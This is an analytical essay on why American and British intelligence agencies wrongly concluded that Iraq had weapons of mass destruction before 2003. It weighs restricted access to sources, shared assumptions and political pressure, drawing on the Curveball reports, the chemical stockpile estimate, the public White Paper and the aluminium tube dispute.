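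On production, Jones's branch was told that the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) had a new report that settled the matter, but that the branch could not see it because the source was too sensitive. Jones put his reservations in writing on 19 September. The government published the dossier five days later with the firm wording unchanged.

Lord Butler, a retired head of the civil service, led the official inquiry into British intelligence on these weapons. In his *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), he disclosed that MI6 had withdrawn the report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the source. He concluded that senior officials should have arranged for the specialists to read the report and should not have judged its significance themselves.

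Jones objected to the dossier's certainty but did not claim that Iraq had disarmed, and he reached his view without reading the secret report. If he had read it, he could have challenged the source before publication, when a challenge could still have changed the text. MI6 withheld a report that supported the dossier, which was arguably worse than the CIA withholding facts that would have weakened its claim about the drones, because the people best qualified to find fault with the report could not read it.

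### The case for keeping the lists short

Intelligence agencies have good reasons to restrict information about their sources. Saddam Hussein's government would probably have killed any informant it discovered, and each additional person who reads about a source increases the risk of discovery. The danger can come from inside the agency. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer arrested in 1994, had sold Moscow the names of the agency's Soviet informants, and the Soviet government executed at least ten of them.

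The CIA also had very few sources in Iraq and could not easily replace any it lost. An officer who took up his post in 2001 told the Senate committee that the agency then had four Iraqi informants, none of whom reported on banned weapons. Another CIA officer, explaining why the agency had not placed one of its own people in the country, said that "it takes a rare officer" to go in and survive scrutiny for long. Foreign services can also stop sharing their informants' reports if the recipients pass them around too freely.

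Leaks worried the Silberman-Robb commission as well. Its *List of Findings and Recommendations* urged that every inspector general in the intelligence agencies be ready to investigate them. It also called for fewer losses from authorised disclosures, meaning secrets that officials release on purpose. Powell's speech was one such disclosure, since he described four informants to a worldwide television audience. But the same list recommended rebuilding the agencies' computer systems so that they could share more information.

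The Senate committee accepted that sources need protection, but it thought the agencies withheld too much when they weighed the benefits and risks of sharing. Investigators had already blamed poor information sharing for part of the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. The committee asked the agencies to reconsider whether giving more cleared analysts access was more dangerous than leaving them "in the dark".

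The committee wanted to extend access only to analysts who were already cleared to handle secrets and whose job was to judge these particular reports. In Curveball's case, they needed the warnings about his behaviour and reliability, but not his name. The CIA could have passed on those warnings without making him much easier to find.

The committee looked at two disasters in which agencies had shared too little, but it gave no comparable count of informants exposed by wider sharing. Its evidence shows that withholding information did harm in the Iraq case, but not how to balance sharing against protection for every source. The case for sharing is strongest for facts about a source's reliability, which are often less dangerous to pass on than facts about the source's identity.

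### Did the people with fuller access judge better?

If restricted access caused the error, people with more access should have made better judgments than those with less. The table compares the two groups on the main disputed subjects. The last row concerns separate papers on terrorism, not the October estimate.

| Judgment | What some analysts could not see | Who could not see it | Did fuller access produce better judgment? |
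|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq has mobile biological plants | Warnings about Curveball | Many biological analysts outside the CIA | Mixed: the CIA's European division doubted him, but the CIA's biological analysts knew of several warnings and trusted him |
| The mapping software points to attacks on the United States | Facts suggesting a buyer's mistake | Every agency except the CIA, until November 2002 | Partly: one CIA analyst wanted weaker wording, and three military agencies dissented once they had the facts |
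| The small drones are probably for biological attack | Nothing that the Senate committee identified | Nobody | No difference in access: the Air Force judged better on technical grounds |
| Iraq has resumed making chemical weapons | That more frequent satellite images might explain the extra activity | Analysts who did not follow changes in collection | Unclear: no group is known to have made the connection |
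| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme | The CIA's testing of the aluminium tubes | Energy Department specialists, whom the CIA did not invite | No: the Energy Department was right about the tubes |
| Iraq tried to buy uranium from Niger | The name of the foreign service behind the reports | Readers of a CIA paper of February 2002, apart from the Vice President | No: INR doubted the story from the start |
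| Iraq and al-Qaeda had no formal relationship | Details of sources and operations | Analysts outside the CIA | Yes: the CIA's judgment held up |

The results give the explanation limited support. It fits the mapping software best, because agencies changed their position after they received the missing facts. It fits the mobile plants less well. If the CIA had shared the warnings about Curveball more widely, INR might have written a dissent. But the CIA's biological analysts already had those warnings and knew much more about him than their colleagues at INR did, and they were still defending him in December 2002.

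The Niger story counts more clearly against this explanation. In October 2001 and February 2002, the CIA circulated reports from a foreign service that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. The second report included what it called the "verbatim text" of the agreement, which impressed analysts at the CIA and the DIA. When a CIA analyst asked about the source, the Directorate of Operations assured him that it was "very credible". INR's analysts stayed doubtful for reasons that required no secret information. They thought Niger probably could not deliver the uranium because a French-led consortium controlled its mines, and that Iraq would be "bound to be caught". According to the Commission's *List of Findings and Recommendations*, the documents that later surfaced to support the story were transparent forgeries that the agencies had failed to check promptly.

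In other cases the relevant facts were available but nobody used them. Analysts who thought Iraq's chemical sites had become busier overlooked the increase in satellite coverage, and the Commission found that the imagery collectors had not explained its effect well enough. Yet one analyst told the Senate committee that a "constant feedback mechanism" had let his colleagues distinguish new activity from the effect of increased coverage. Two CIA regional analysts said they had never noticed the increase. The information probably got lost in routine work, since neither inquiry blamed a secrecy rule.

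In another example, the agencies' estimate listed the renovation of a vaccine plant at Dawrah among the signs that Iraq might be restoring its capacity to make biological weapons. The plant had originally made vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease, and Iraq said in 1999 that it would do so again. The United States had blocked Iraqi requests to import the vaccine for years, but began approving them in 1999 after learning that Iraq really had an outbreak. The estimate left this out, though a CIA analyst who specialised in Iraq later explained it to the committee. One of the CIA's biological analysts knew of no effort to work out how Iraq's mass vaccination campaigns had affected activity at such plants.

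The terrorism papers are the best evidence that full access can help. Only CIA analysts received the source and operational details behind many of the reports on Iraq and al-Qaeda. They concluded that the two had no "established, formal" relationship, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq-Al Qaeda Link Discounted* (2004) reported that the committee found this reasonable. The analysts also told their readers more about the evidence, describing the source when information came from a single source, an untested one or a foreign service.

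The estimate did not do this for Curveball, who was all three. CIA analysts had privileged access in both cases, so access alone cannot explain why only one set of papers was careful. The committee warned against taking comfort from the terrorism papers. Withholding the details had limited debate among the agencies even though the conclusion turned out well, and next time it might cause them to miss an early warning.

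Wider sharing also could not have supplied evidence that nobody had. The committee found that after 1998 the United States had no human source inside Iraq collecting information on banned weapons. Full access would have shown analysts how weak their sources were, but it would not have given them a reliable source on what Iraq was doing.

### What the warnings about Curveball were worth

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a hidden warning can matter. Suppose an analyst puts the odds that Iraq has mobile plants at 1 to 1. An informant then describes the plants. The analyst trusts him, and considers his report nine times as likely if the plants exist as if they do not. Multiplying the starting odds by nine gives 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%.

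Now suppose the analyst learns that the informant's own handlers have doubts and that he gains from telling a good story. He might have said the same thing even if it were false, so the analyst decides that the report is only 1.5 times as likely if the plants exist as if they don't. The odds become 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. The informant's story is the same, but the analyst has gone from near certainty to little better than a guess and could not honestly write that Iraq "has" mobile plants.

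The INR analyst described a similar drop in confidence when he told the Senate committee how little would remain without Curveball. He said this after the war, when everyone knew that Curveball was unreliable, so it does not prove that he would have dissented in 2002. But he was one of the people the CIA had kept its warnings from, and his answer suggests that those warnings could have changed at least one agency's position.

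The calculation also helps to explain why the same warnings had so little effect inside the CIA, because the result depends as much on the analyst's starting odds as on the informant. An analyst who is already 80% sure that Iraq has mobile plants starts at odds of 4 to 1. Curveball's report raises those odds to 36 to 1, or about 97%, if the analyst trusts him, and to 6 to 1, or about 86%, if the analyst discounts him. An analyst who starts out that confident can accept every doubt about the informant and remain fairly sure that the plants exist.

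## The views that shared assumptions or political demand caused it

Many analysts started out that confident in 2002, including some who had never seen a restricted report. That suggests a simpler explanation than secrecy: nearly everyone already believed that Iraq was armed, so it mattered little who could read which file. The Silberman-Robb commission came close to this view in *Case Study*, its report's chapter on Iraq. It argued that before the attacks of September 2001, each agency had only a small part of the relevant information and none had all of it, whereas on Iraq the problem was that "most analysts were thinking the same thing".

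Critics of the Bush administration argue instead that the White House wanted a public case for war, and that the agencies supplied one whether or not anyone ordered them to.

### Where the belief came from

Iraq's past conduct gave analysts good reason to suspect it. It had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. In November 1990 the American agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer to having one than almost anyone had expected. The Commission called this discovery humbling. Analysts learned from it that failing to find an Iraqi programme did not mean there was none.

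In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, who ran Iraq's weapons programmes, defected, and Iraq then admitted that it had concealed work on the nerve agent VX. In June 1998 American tests found traces of VX on fragments of an Iraqi missile warhead, although Iraq denied ever putting VX in a weapon. A month later UN inspectors found papers suggesting that Iraq had fired far fewer chemical munitions at Iran than the inspectors had thought, so more might be left. Iraqi officials would not let them keep the papers. All of this concerned weapons made before 1991, but analysts took it as a sign that Iraq was still hiding things.

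By 1999 the agencies could hold the belief without new evidence. Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* quotes what they told Congress that year, while Bill Clinton was president. They said they had no direct evidence that Iraq had rebuilt its programmes since the American and British air strikes of December 1998, but that "given its past behavior, this type of activity must be regarded as likely".

The Commission thought the analysts' hypothesis about Iraq was reasonable, but objected that it had "hardened into a presumption" that they no longer tested. The Senate Intelligence Committee more harshly called this "group think", a term the psychologist Irving Janis coined in the 1970s for bad decisions made when members of a group conform to what they take to be its consensus. The committee reported that analysts examined few alternatives, gathered information selectively, withheld criticism and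 rationalised together, which are all symptoms of group think. It added that the agencies had just been heavily criticised for missing the September 2001 plot, which probably made them readier to see threats.

### Evidence that could only confirm

The CIA's nuclear analysts told the Commission that they could not imagine having concluded that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme unless a very well-placed and reliable informant had told them so, and they had no such informant. In effect, they required proof that the programme did not exist, when they should have required proof that it did. American policy also put the burden of proof on Iraq, which made sense as a diplomatic demand on a government that had lied to inspectors but much less sense as a rule for working out what was true.

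The agencies made the same presumption when they collected intelligence. According to the Senate committee, they instructed officers who ran informants to find out how much banned weaponry Iraq was making and where it had hidden its stocks, but none of the instructions told officers to find out whether it had any. A former manager on the CIA's Iraqi weapons task force said the agency had tended to dismiss informants who denied that the programmes existed, because it thought they were repeating the party line. Analysts generally assumed that these informants were lying or ignorant, and valued those who reported weapons.

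This selection would have made the reporting alarming whatever Iraq was doing. The people who gathered intelligence wrote reports when informants described secret factories, but gave little attention to informants who said there was nothing to find. The Commission's *List of Findings and Recommendations* said these collectors had "tunnel vision" because they had absorbed the analysts' consensus and ignored what did not fit it.

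Analysts also misread Iraq's frequent use of front companies to buy equipment in breach of UN sanctions. They reasoned that an honest buyer would have no need to hide, but Iraq bought ordinary goods the same way. Specialists who monitored its trade under the UN's oil-for-food programme knew several reasons for the secrecy: the UN often refused legitimate items that might also have a military use, its paperwork was slow, and secret deals made it easier for Iraqi managers to take a cut.

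American analysts also dismissed Iraqi denials. When Iraq said its aluminium tubes were for artillery rockets, they called this a "cover story". They later treated the UN inspectors' failure to find weapons in much the same way. The Commission said that analysts had built a theory about the tubes that "almost could not be disproved".

That complaint rests on a rule of probability. If finding a weapon would have made it more likely that Iraq was armed, then searching and finding nothing must make it less likely. The drop may be very small if the Iraqis were good at hiding things, but it cannot become a rise. The estimate's key judgments turned it into a rise by attributing the gaps in the evidence to Iraq's "vigorous" concealment and warning that the agencies were probably seeing only part of its efforts. A reader who took that admission of ignorance seriously would have concluded that the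 danger was greater than the estimate described.

### The possibility nobody examined

The agencies knew that sanctions were hurting Saddam Hussein. In a December 1993 estimate of his chances of staying in power, they called sanctions his "Achilles' heel." But they also listed as an assumption that he would not fully comply with the UN. A June 1995 paper predicted that he would offer a little information about biological weapons and return to confrontation if this brought no sanctions relief within three months. The Commission found no sign that anyone had considered whether he might get rid of the weapons to end the sanctions.

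He had in fact done so in 1991. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he expected weak inspections after the Gulf War and hid much of what he had. When the inspections proved intrusive, he ordered Hussein Kamil to destroy large quantities of undeclared weapons that July, and Iraq kept no adequate record of the destruction. He then needed to convince the UN that the weapons were gone to end the sanctions, but he did not want Iran to know how weak he was. So Iraq kept obstructing inspectors even when it had nothing to hide from them.

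Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group, thought that only six or seven senior officials had known of the decision to halt the programmes. When Saddam told his military leaders in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, the news surprised them, and many commanders apparently went on believing in a hidden reserve. This makes it hard to blame American analysts for failing to discover that Iraq had no such weapons.

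The Commission didn't blame analysts for concluding that Saddam Hussein had kept the weapons, because it thought a proper study of his motives would probably have led to the same conclusion. It criticised them for failing to consider the alternative at all. If they had written down "he may be telling the truth" as a possibility, they would have had a reason to examine Curveball and the rest of their evidence more critically.

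### From a tanker truck to 500 tonnes

The estimate's section on chemical weapons shows the presumption most clearly. No agency dissented from it, and withheld reports played only a small part. The judgment that Iraq had resumed production relied on the presence of Samarra tanker trucks, a type Iraq had regularly used in chemical shipments in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War.

From March 2002 onwards, analysts saw these trucks, and other signs they thought suspicious, at about eleven ammunition depots and similar sites. According to the Commission, they inferred that the trucks indicated chemical munitions, that the scale of the movements meant Iraq had already distributed chemical weapons to its forces, and that Iraq must therefore have produced new ones within the past year.

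Nothing in the images identified the chemicals. Analysts named mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX because Iraq had made them before and, they judged, still could. No report described a stockpile of 100 to 500 tonnes either. Analysts based the lower figure on gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old stocks and on estimates of what it could produce. They based the upper figure on practical limits, such as the small number of weapons Iraq had to carry the agent, and it roughly matched what Iraq had held in 1991. An INR analyst told the Senate committee that colleagues had calculated the upper figure "very poorly". He had not dissented, because he found "up to" 500 tonnes plausible.

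Suppose an analyst considered each of the three steps 70% likely, given the one before (the figures are invented). The chance that all three were true would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chain as a whole would probably be wrong even though each step was probably right. Even at 90% a step, the chance falls to 73%. An analyst who writes "we assess" at each stage and never multiplies can easily miss this, and a reader who sees only the last stage cannot notice it.

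The 34% measures only how far the sightings could support the new claim about production, not the probability that Iraq had chemical weapons. Some of Iraq's pre-1991 stock might have survived, as the agencies had believed for years, and Iraq might have made new agent without a Samarra truck nearby. Having sightings at eleven depots added little support, because if analysts had misread the truck at one depot, they had probably misread it at the others too.

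The analysts also had some reports from informants, but told the Senate committee that they had not considered these highly reliable and had relied mainly on the images. Some of the reports were very bad. One described a factory making castor oil for use in sarin, although castor beans yield a different poison, ricin. Analysts noticed the mistake and decided that the factory could make both. Another informant, a chemist, claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognised this as absurd but still accepted his claim that Iraq had learned to stabilise VX. After the war, one analyst said of his reporting that "half seems credible and half seems preposterous".

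Restricted access did do some damage. A third informant reported on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and on missiles. Few people in such a secretive government could have known about all four. But each analyst saw only the reports in their own field, so none could tell that the same man was supplying reports in the others.

The biological judgment also made analysts more confident in the chemical one. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq didn't have much of a chemical programme before Curveball's reports arrived. They then reasoned that if Iraq was making and hiding biological weapons, it was probably doing the same with chemical ones. Curveball, an asylum seeker, had described biological weapons on trailers. His account helped to convince people that Iraq had hundreds of tonnes of chemical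 weapons, though he had no first-hand knowledge of them.

After the war, the government's satellite image specialists re-examined the al-Musayyib barracks, one of the most suspicious sites. They concluded, with help from the barracks' former commanders, that the activity there had been ordinary maintenance and supply.

### More pictures, more trucks

Extra satellite coverage, which followed a change in American priorities, may explain part of the apparent increase in activity. Until 2000, American satellites over Iraq had mainly supported the pilots who patrolled the no-fly zones. A study that year recommended moving some of that effort to suspected weapons sites. The number of images of those sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, and in March 2002 the United States expanded its coverage there and around Baghdad. Analysts began to see the new truck movements that same month.

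Taking more photographs can make activity seem to increase when it hasn't. If a tanker truck is at a depot one day in ten, year after year, twenty photographs a year will show it about twice and fifty will show it about five times. Someone who counts the sightings without dividing by the number of photographs will report that activity has more than doubled.

Analysts could at least have compared new images with old ones at a site that satellites had photographed regularly for years. Many of the ammunition depots had no such record. Al-Musayyib had none because nobody had previously linked it to chemical or biological weapons. The Commission could not establish how much of the apparent increase came from the extra photographs.

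Better communication between the people who took the images and those who interpreted them would have weakened the case that Iraq was producing new chemical weapons. But the presumption that Iraq was making them also made analysts more likely to misread the images. Analysts who seriously doubted it would have had more reason to ask why the evidence had suddenly improved.

### Jervis's objections

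Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, accepted much of this account but thought the inquiries had drawn the wrong lesson from it. He reviewed the official American and British reports in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) and developed his argument in the book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He agreed that analysts had neglected alternatives and negative evidence. But he argued that better methods would mostly have made them less certain, and that they would still have concluded that Iraq probably had the weapons because that was the most plausible reading of what they knew.

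Jervis argued that a sound method can produce a wrong answer. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about them and obstructed inspectors at great cost to his country. The true explanation, that he had destroyed the weapons and then behaved as though he hadn't, was much stranger than the idea that he still had them. Jervis thought the inquiries, which had the benefit of hindsight, were too quick to assume that a conclusion so wrong must have come from bad reasoning.

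The book pairs Iraq with the CIA's failure to foresee the Iranian revolution of 1979. *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Hudson Institute review of the book, argued that secrets are rarely at the heart of a revolution, whose outcome even the revolutionaries cannot predict. In Iraq, it argued, there was a secret to steal, the 1991 order, but the agencies had nobody who could steal it.

Jervis also thought "groupthink" was the wrong term. Janis had studied small groups whose members meet face to face, value their place in the group and keep quiet to preserve it. The analysts who worked on Iraq were scattered across rival agencies, and some had been arguing bitterly over the aluminium tubes since 2001. They shared a belief, but people can come to share a belief because they have looked at the same history and found the same thing plausible. The distinction affects the remedy, because inviting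 criticism may help a group whose members are keeping doubts to themselves but will produce little from people who sincerely agree.

The Senate committee's evidence supports him on this. It includes many examples of analysts explaining away awkward facts, and far fewer of analysts who privately doubted that Iraq was armed and suppressed the doubt. The committee did find cases of people conforming in a minor way, by letting a phrase pass. The DIA proposed deleting the word "primarily" from a sentence saying that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry "primarily" to make weapons, then decided that the point did not merit a footnote. CIA analysts said afterwards that they didn't believe the word either.

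His counterfactual is persuasive, and the Commission's judgment about Saddam's motives agrees with it, but lower confidence might still have mattered a great deal. "Iraq probably kept some old chemical shells, and we have very little recent information" is a different message from "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", even if both come from people who would make the same best guess. Whether lower confidence would have changed any votes in Congress, or anything the President did, is a question about politics.

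### What the inquiries found about political pressure

Both inquiries looked for political interference and reported finding none. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgments on Iraqi weapons, or that Vice President Dick Cheney's visits to the CIA were attempts to do so. The Commission reported that analysts "universally" said political pressure had never led them to alter a conclusion. The Commission's *List of Findings and Recommendations* added, however, that the "pervasive conventional wisdom" that Saddam still had the weapons had affected the analysts' work.

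The Commission did not examine the policymakers' side of the relationship. AFIO (2014), an association of former intelligence officers, noted that the White House itself had set that limit.

Three Democrats on the Senate committee, John Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, had already objected, in additional views attached to its 2004 report, that the report left out the atmosphere in which analysts had worked. Senior officials had announced their conclusions before the estimate was written. On 26 August 2002, two weeks before any senator wrote to request it, Cheney said in a speech that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. The senators also cited the CIA's ombudsman for politicisation, who hears complaints about political pressure on analysts. He had told the committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than anything he had seen in 32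 years at the agency.

The ombudsman's testimony is strong evidence that pressure existed, but weaker evidence that it caused the error about weapons. He had been looking into complaints about a paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda, and on that subject the CIA's analysts still denied a formal relationship. If officials pushed hardest where the analysts resisted, it is hard to argue that pressure explains the judgments on which everyone agreed.

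But on al-Qaeda, officials wanted analysts to adopt a view that the analysts thought false. On weapons, the analysts already leaned the way the officials wanted, so they would not have resisted pressure in that direction. The pressure could have had an effect without anyone changing a conclusion, if someone left out a qualification or let a doubtful source go unchallenged. That person might not have thought of this as yielding to pressure.

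Paul Pillar was the CIA's senior analyst for the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, according to *Why U.S. Intelligence Failed, Redux* (Parry, 2006). In a 2006 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He argued that analysts knew which answers would be welcome and which would bring more questions, and that this could bias their work without their noticing. He thought the inquiries could catch only the crudest interference, because they had largely relied on asking analysts whether anyone had directly pressured them.

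He was right that interviews are a poor way to detect pressure. People cannot reliably report influences they didn't notice, and an analyst who had noticed would have had to admit to a professional failure. But if pressure works unconsciously and leaves no trace in what people remember, interviews cannot confirm it either.

The political scientist Joshua Rovner tried to avoid this problem in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) by comparing Iraq with earlier disputes between leaders and intelligence agencies. He argued that leaders pressure the agencies when they have publicly committed themselves to a controversial policy and face serious domestic opposition, because agreement from supposedly neutral experts helps them win the argument. On his account, Iraq fitted this pattern in both Washington and London. As the two governments began to sell the war in 2002, intelligence assessments moved towards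 their position. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarised a related argument by Jervis, that presidents need intelligence backing to persuade the public and also want reassurance that one policy is clearly better than the rest.

The earlier assessments give this argument some support. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) found that the shift from them to the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. For example, a DIA paper from September 2002 said there was "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was producing and stockpiling chemical weapons. By then the agencies already had Curveball's reports and knew about the tubes and the truck sightings. A few weeks later the DIA joined the other agencies in stating that Iraq had such weapons.

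That contrast is less damning than it looks, because the DIA paper also judged that Iraq "probably" had chemical munitions and had "likely" resumed some production. The DIA's opinion barely changed between September and October, but its admission of how little evidence supported that opinion disappeared. A wish to please the White House could explain the omission, but so could careless summarising.

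### The public White Paper

The strongest evidence that political demand affected the agencies' written work comes from a separate document, the CIA's unclassified White Paper *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. The CIA published it on 4 October 2002, three days after the board approved the estimate and a week before Congress finished voting to authorise force. The National Intelligence Council had begun work on it in May, after senior White House and departmental officials asked for a public paper. The council then revised the paper's key judgments to match the new estimate, but they did not match it completely.

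| Subject | Secret estimate | Public White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Banned programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 tonnes and possibly 500, with an admission of "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons", with no such admission |
| Aluminium tubes | Named the agencies that disagreed | Mentioned that "some" specialists disagreed, without naming their agencies |
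| Drones | Air Force dissent on their purpose | No dissent |
| Biological attack | Listed ways in which Iraq could deliver the agents | Added that it could potentially use them against the US homeland |

The Senate committee concluded that the agencies had misrepresented their judgments by removing the caveats from the version given to the public, who could not read the secret one. It also found that the added phrase about the homeland conveyed a greater threat than the estimate supported. Members of Congress could read the estimate but could not quote its secret passages in open debate, so any member who noticed the difference could not easily explain it to voters.

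The agencies' own staff had made these changes. Pillar, who had supervised the drafting, told the PBS programme *Frontline* in 2006 that the paper's purpose had been to strengthen the public case for war, and that he regretted his part in it. Officials did not need to dictate the wording, because a government preparing for war had asked for a persuasive document and qualifications would have made it less persuasive.

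The White Paper copied most of the secret estimate's mistakes, so it cannot explain them. Both documents included the unqualified sentence "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons." The White Paper is better evidence of how the agencies presented their beliefs than of how they formed them.

The Senate committee's final report on officials' statements, published in 2008, supports the same conclusion. It found that the agencies' intelligence generally supported what the President and his advisers had said about Iraq's possession of chemical and biological weapons. The intelligence also generally supported their statements on nuclear weapons, but those statements left out the substantial disagreements. Officials went beyond the intelligence most clearly when they suggested that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, a claim for which the agencies had given them the least support. On weapons, they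 could largely repeat what the agencies had told them.

Some critics think this dispute misses the larger issue. In a reply to Jervis, Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* pointed to accounts that neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read the entire estimate at the time, and that the public campaign for war had begun before the agencies wrote it. It concluded that an honest intelligence error could not have caused the invasion. That may well be right, but it concerns why the United States went to war. The agencies could have been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons whether or not anyone relied on them.

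### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations make different predictions about who should have been wrong and when. If restricted access caused the error, people with fuller access should have judged better. If shared assumptions caused it, the same mistaken belief should have appeared among people who had little else in common. If political demand caused it, confidence should have risen with the campaign for war, by more than new evidence could justify.

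The belief was common almost everywhere. The agencies held it under Clinton, and Jervis stressed that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also held it, though White House pressure can hardly have reached them. But the foreign services' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they traded reports with one another. A single source, Curveball, had misled analysts in more than one country.

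Other countries' weapons programmes offer a fairer comparison, because the same American agencies studied them without an invasion in prospect. The Commission's *List of Findings and Recommendations* records that the agencies overestimated Libya's stock of chemical agent and sometimes assumed that a country could use whatever equipment it had bought. They did the same with Iraq, but the Commission praised the analysts on Libya for being willing to reconsider. Nor did the agencies exaggerate every threat, since al-Qaeda's biological programme in Afghanistan turned out to be more advanced than they had thought. Something about Iraq, whether its history or the approaching war, made their views unusually hard to change.

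The chemical judgment is the strongest evidence against restricted access as the main cause. The analysts who wrote it had the relevant images, and the main fact they overlooked, the increase in photography, was not compartmented. The Commission reached a similar view even about Curveball, tracing the biological error "first and foremost" to the strength of the prevailing assumptions. It noted that even if nobody had warned against him, analysts would have been wrong to base so broad a conclusion on one man whom no American had been able to question.

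Assumptions are much harder to separate from political demand, since in 2002 both pushed analysts in the same direction. Analysts told the Commission that the "impending war" had affected their approach. They leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face whatever Iraq had. An analyst who did this out of concern for the troops could write the same sentence as one who wanted to please the White House.

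The successive drafts of the estimate would help show which explanation is right, though Tenet withheld those of the biological section. If the first draft stated as fact that Iraq had the weapons, assumptions are the more likely cause, because the drafters had copied so much from older papers. If the wording became more certain after conversations with officials, with no new reporting in between, that would be good evidence of political demand. If it became more certain because doubters deferred to colleagues who claimed to know more than they could share, secrecy would be more to blame.

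## Why the recorded dissents did not correct the estimate

No agency objected in writing to the estimate's claims about chemical weapons. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, did object to its claims about Iraq's aluminium tubes, and they were right. The Energy Department, which is responsible for American work on centrifuges, had disputed the CIA's reading of the tubes since April 2001, and INR took its side. The estimate included both agencies' objections at length but kept the majority's reading.

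The Commission thought the dispute over the tubes was largely technical and that the important facts were "known or knowable" at the time. A written dissent should therefore have had a better chance of correcting a mistaken majority on the tubes than on any other question in the estimate.

### Rotor or rocket

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, but a bomb needs a high concentration of the slightly lighter uranium-235. In a gas centrifuge, a tube called a rotor spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches very little uranium, so engineers link thousands of them in a cascade and run it continuously for years.

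The wall of an 81 mm tube turning 90,000 times a minute moves at about 380 metres a second, faster than sound. A good rotor is therefore thin, light, strong and very evenly made. A rocket motor case is also a strong metal tube, but it only has to hold the pressure of burning propellant for a short time, so its wall can be thicker.

The tubes Iraq wanted were made of 7075-T6, a very hard and strong aluminium alloy. International rules controlled tubes of this kind more than 75 mm wide, and UN resolutions banned Iraq from importing them for any purpose, so the CIA was right that the purchase was illegal. On 10 April 2001 its analysts wrote that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". They gave no technical reasons and acknowledged that aluminium would be a step backward from the steel centrifuges Iraq had been about to mass-produce before the Gulf War.

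The Energy Department's analysts replied the next day that the tubes were half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested successfully in 1990, and that they had seen no sign of the other purchases a large centrifuge plant would require. Iraq's agents were collecting quotes and haggling over prices, which looked more like ordinary military buying than a secret nuclear project. The analysts suspected the tubes were for rockets but admitted that they had not found a rocket the tubes fitted.

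Four weeks later they had found that Iraq had used similar tubes for an 81 mm artillery rocket made at its Nasser factory, where 66,737 of the tubes remained in 1996. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later listed the measurements side by side.

| | Tubes Iraq sought in 2001 | Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | Closest Zippe rotor | Beams rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm | About 900 mm |
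| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm |
| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | 69.85 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 3.175 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | A different aluminium alloy | Duralumin, another aluminium alloy |

In July 2001 CIA analysts wrote that the tubes' dimensions "match" the design of Gernot Zippe, a centrifuge pioneer, but only the inner diameter came close. The rotor designed by Jesse Beams, another pioneer, was a better fit. However, Iraq had tried a version of the Beams machine in the late 1980s and abandoned it after trouble with vibration and leaking seals. According to the Energy Department, nobody had ever run Beams machines in a cascade.

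The estimate included a CIA chart comparing the tubes with several centrifuges. The chart listed the wall of Zippe's rotor as 2.8 mm thick, although the Energy Department's analysts had told the CIA several times that it was 1 mm. Zippe confirmed to those analysts that his walls were no thicker than that. The chart also left out the 1996 rocket tubes, the only ones that matched exactly.

All the agencies agreed that Iraq could modify the tubes to make centrifuge rotors. The Energy Department's analysts thought this would take years of new research and produce a very poor machine. One analyst's first reaction was that if Iraq really meant to use these tubes for centrifuges, "we should just give them the tubes". Iraq would need 12,000 to 16,000 such centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year, and only Russia and a European consortium were known to operate more than 10,000.

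### Why such good tubes?

The CIA had a better argument about tolerances, the amounts by which a finished tube may differ from its specified dimensions. Iraq was asking for tighter tolerances than a short-range rocket normally needs. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialised in conventional weapons, judged the tubes "highly unlikely to be intended for rocket motor cases". Its support made the CIA's analysts more confident.

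But the Center's analyst did not know the specifications of the Medusa, an Italian rocket Iraq was copying, which used tubes of the same alloy and size. He had never read the Energy Department's papers or talked to the people who wrote them. He knew the department's position only from the CIA and the DIA, which strongly disagreed with it. After the war, the Center told the Senate committee that lightweight rockets typically use this alloy.

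Pentagon rocket engineers agreed that Iraq's tolerances for the tubes were tighter than a cheap rocket required, but they could easily see why an inexperienced engineer would ask for them. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* explains that engineers who lack confidence in their own skills will copy a foreign design as exactly as they can. The Energy Department added that bicycle seat posts are made as precisely as Iraq's tubes, and that a centrifuge rotor needs tolerances two to five times tighter.

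The estimate also treated the tubes' price, up to $17.50 each, as a sign of a special national project, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a similar tube.

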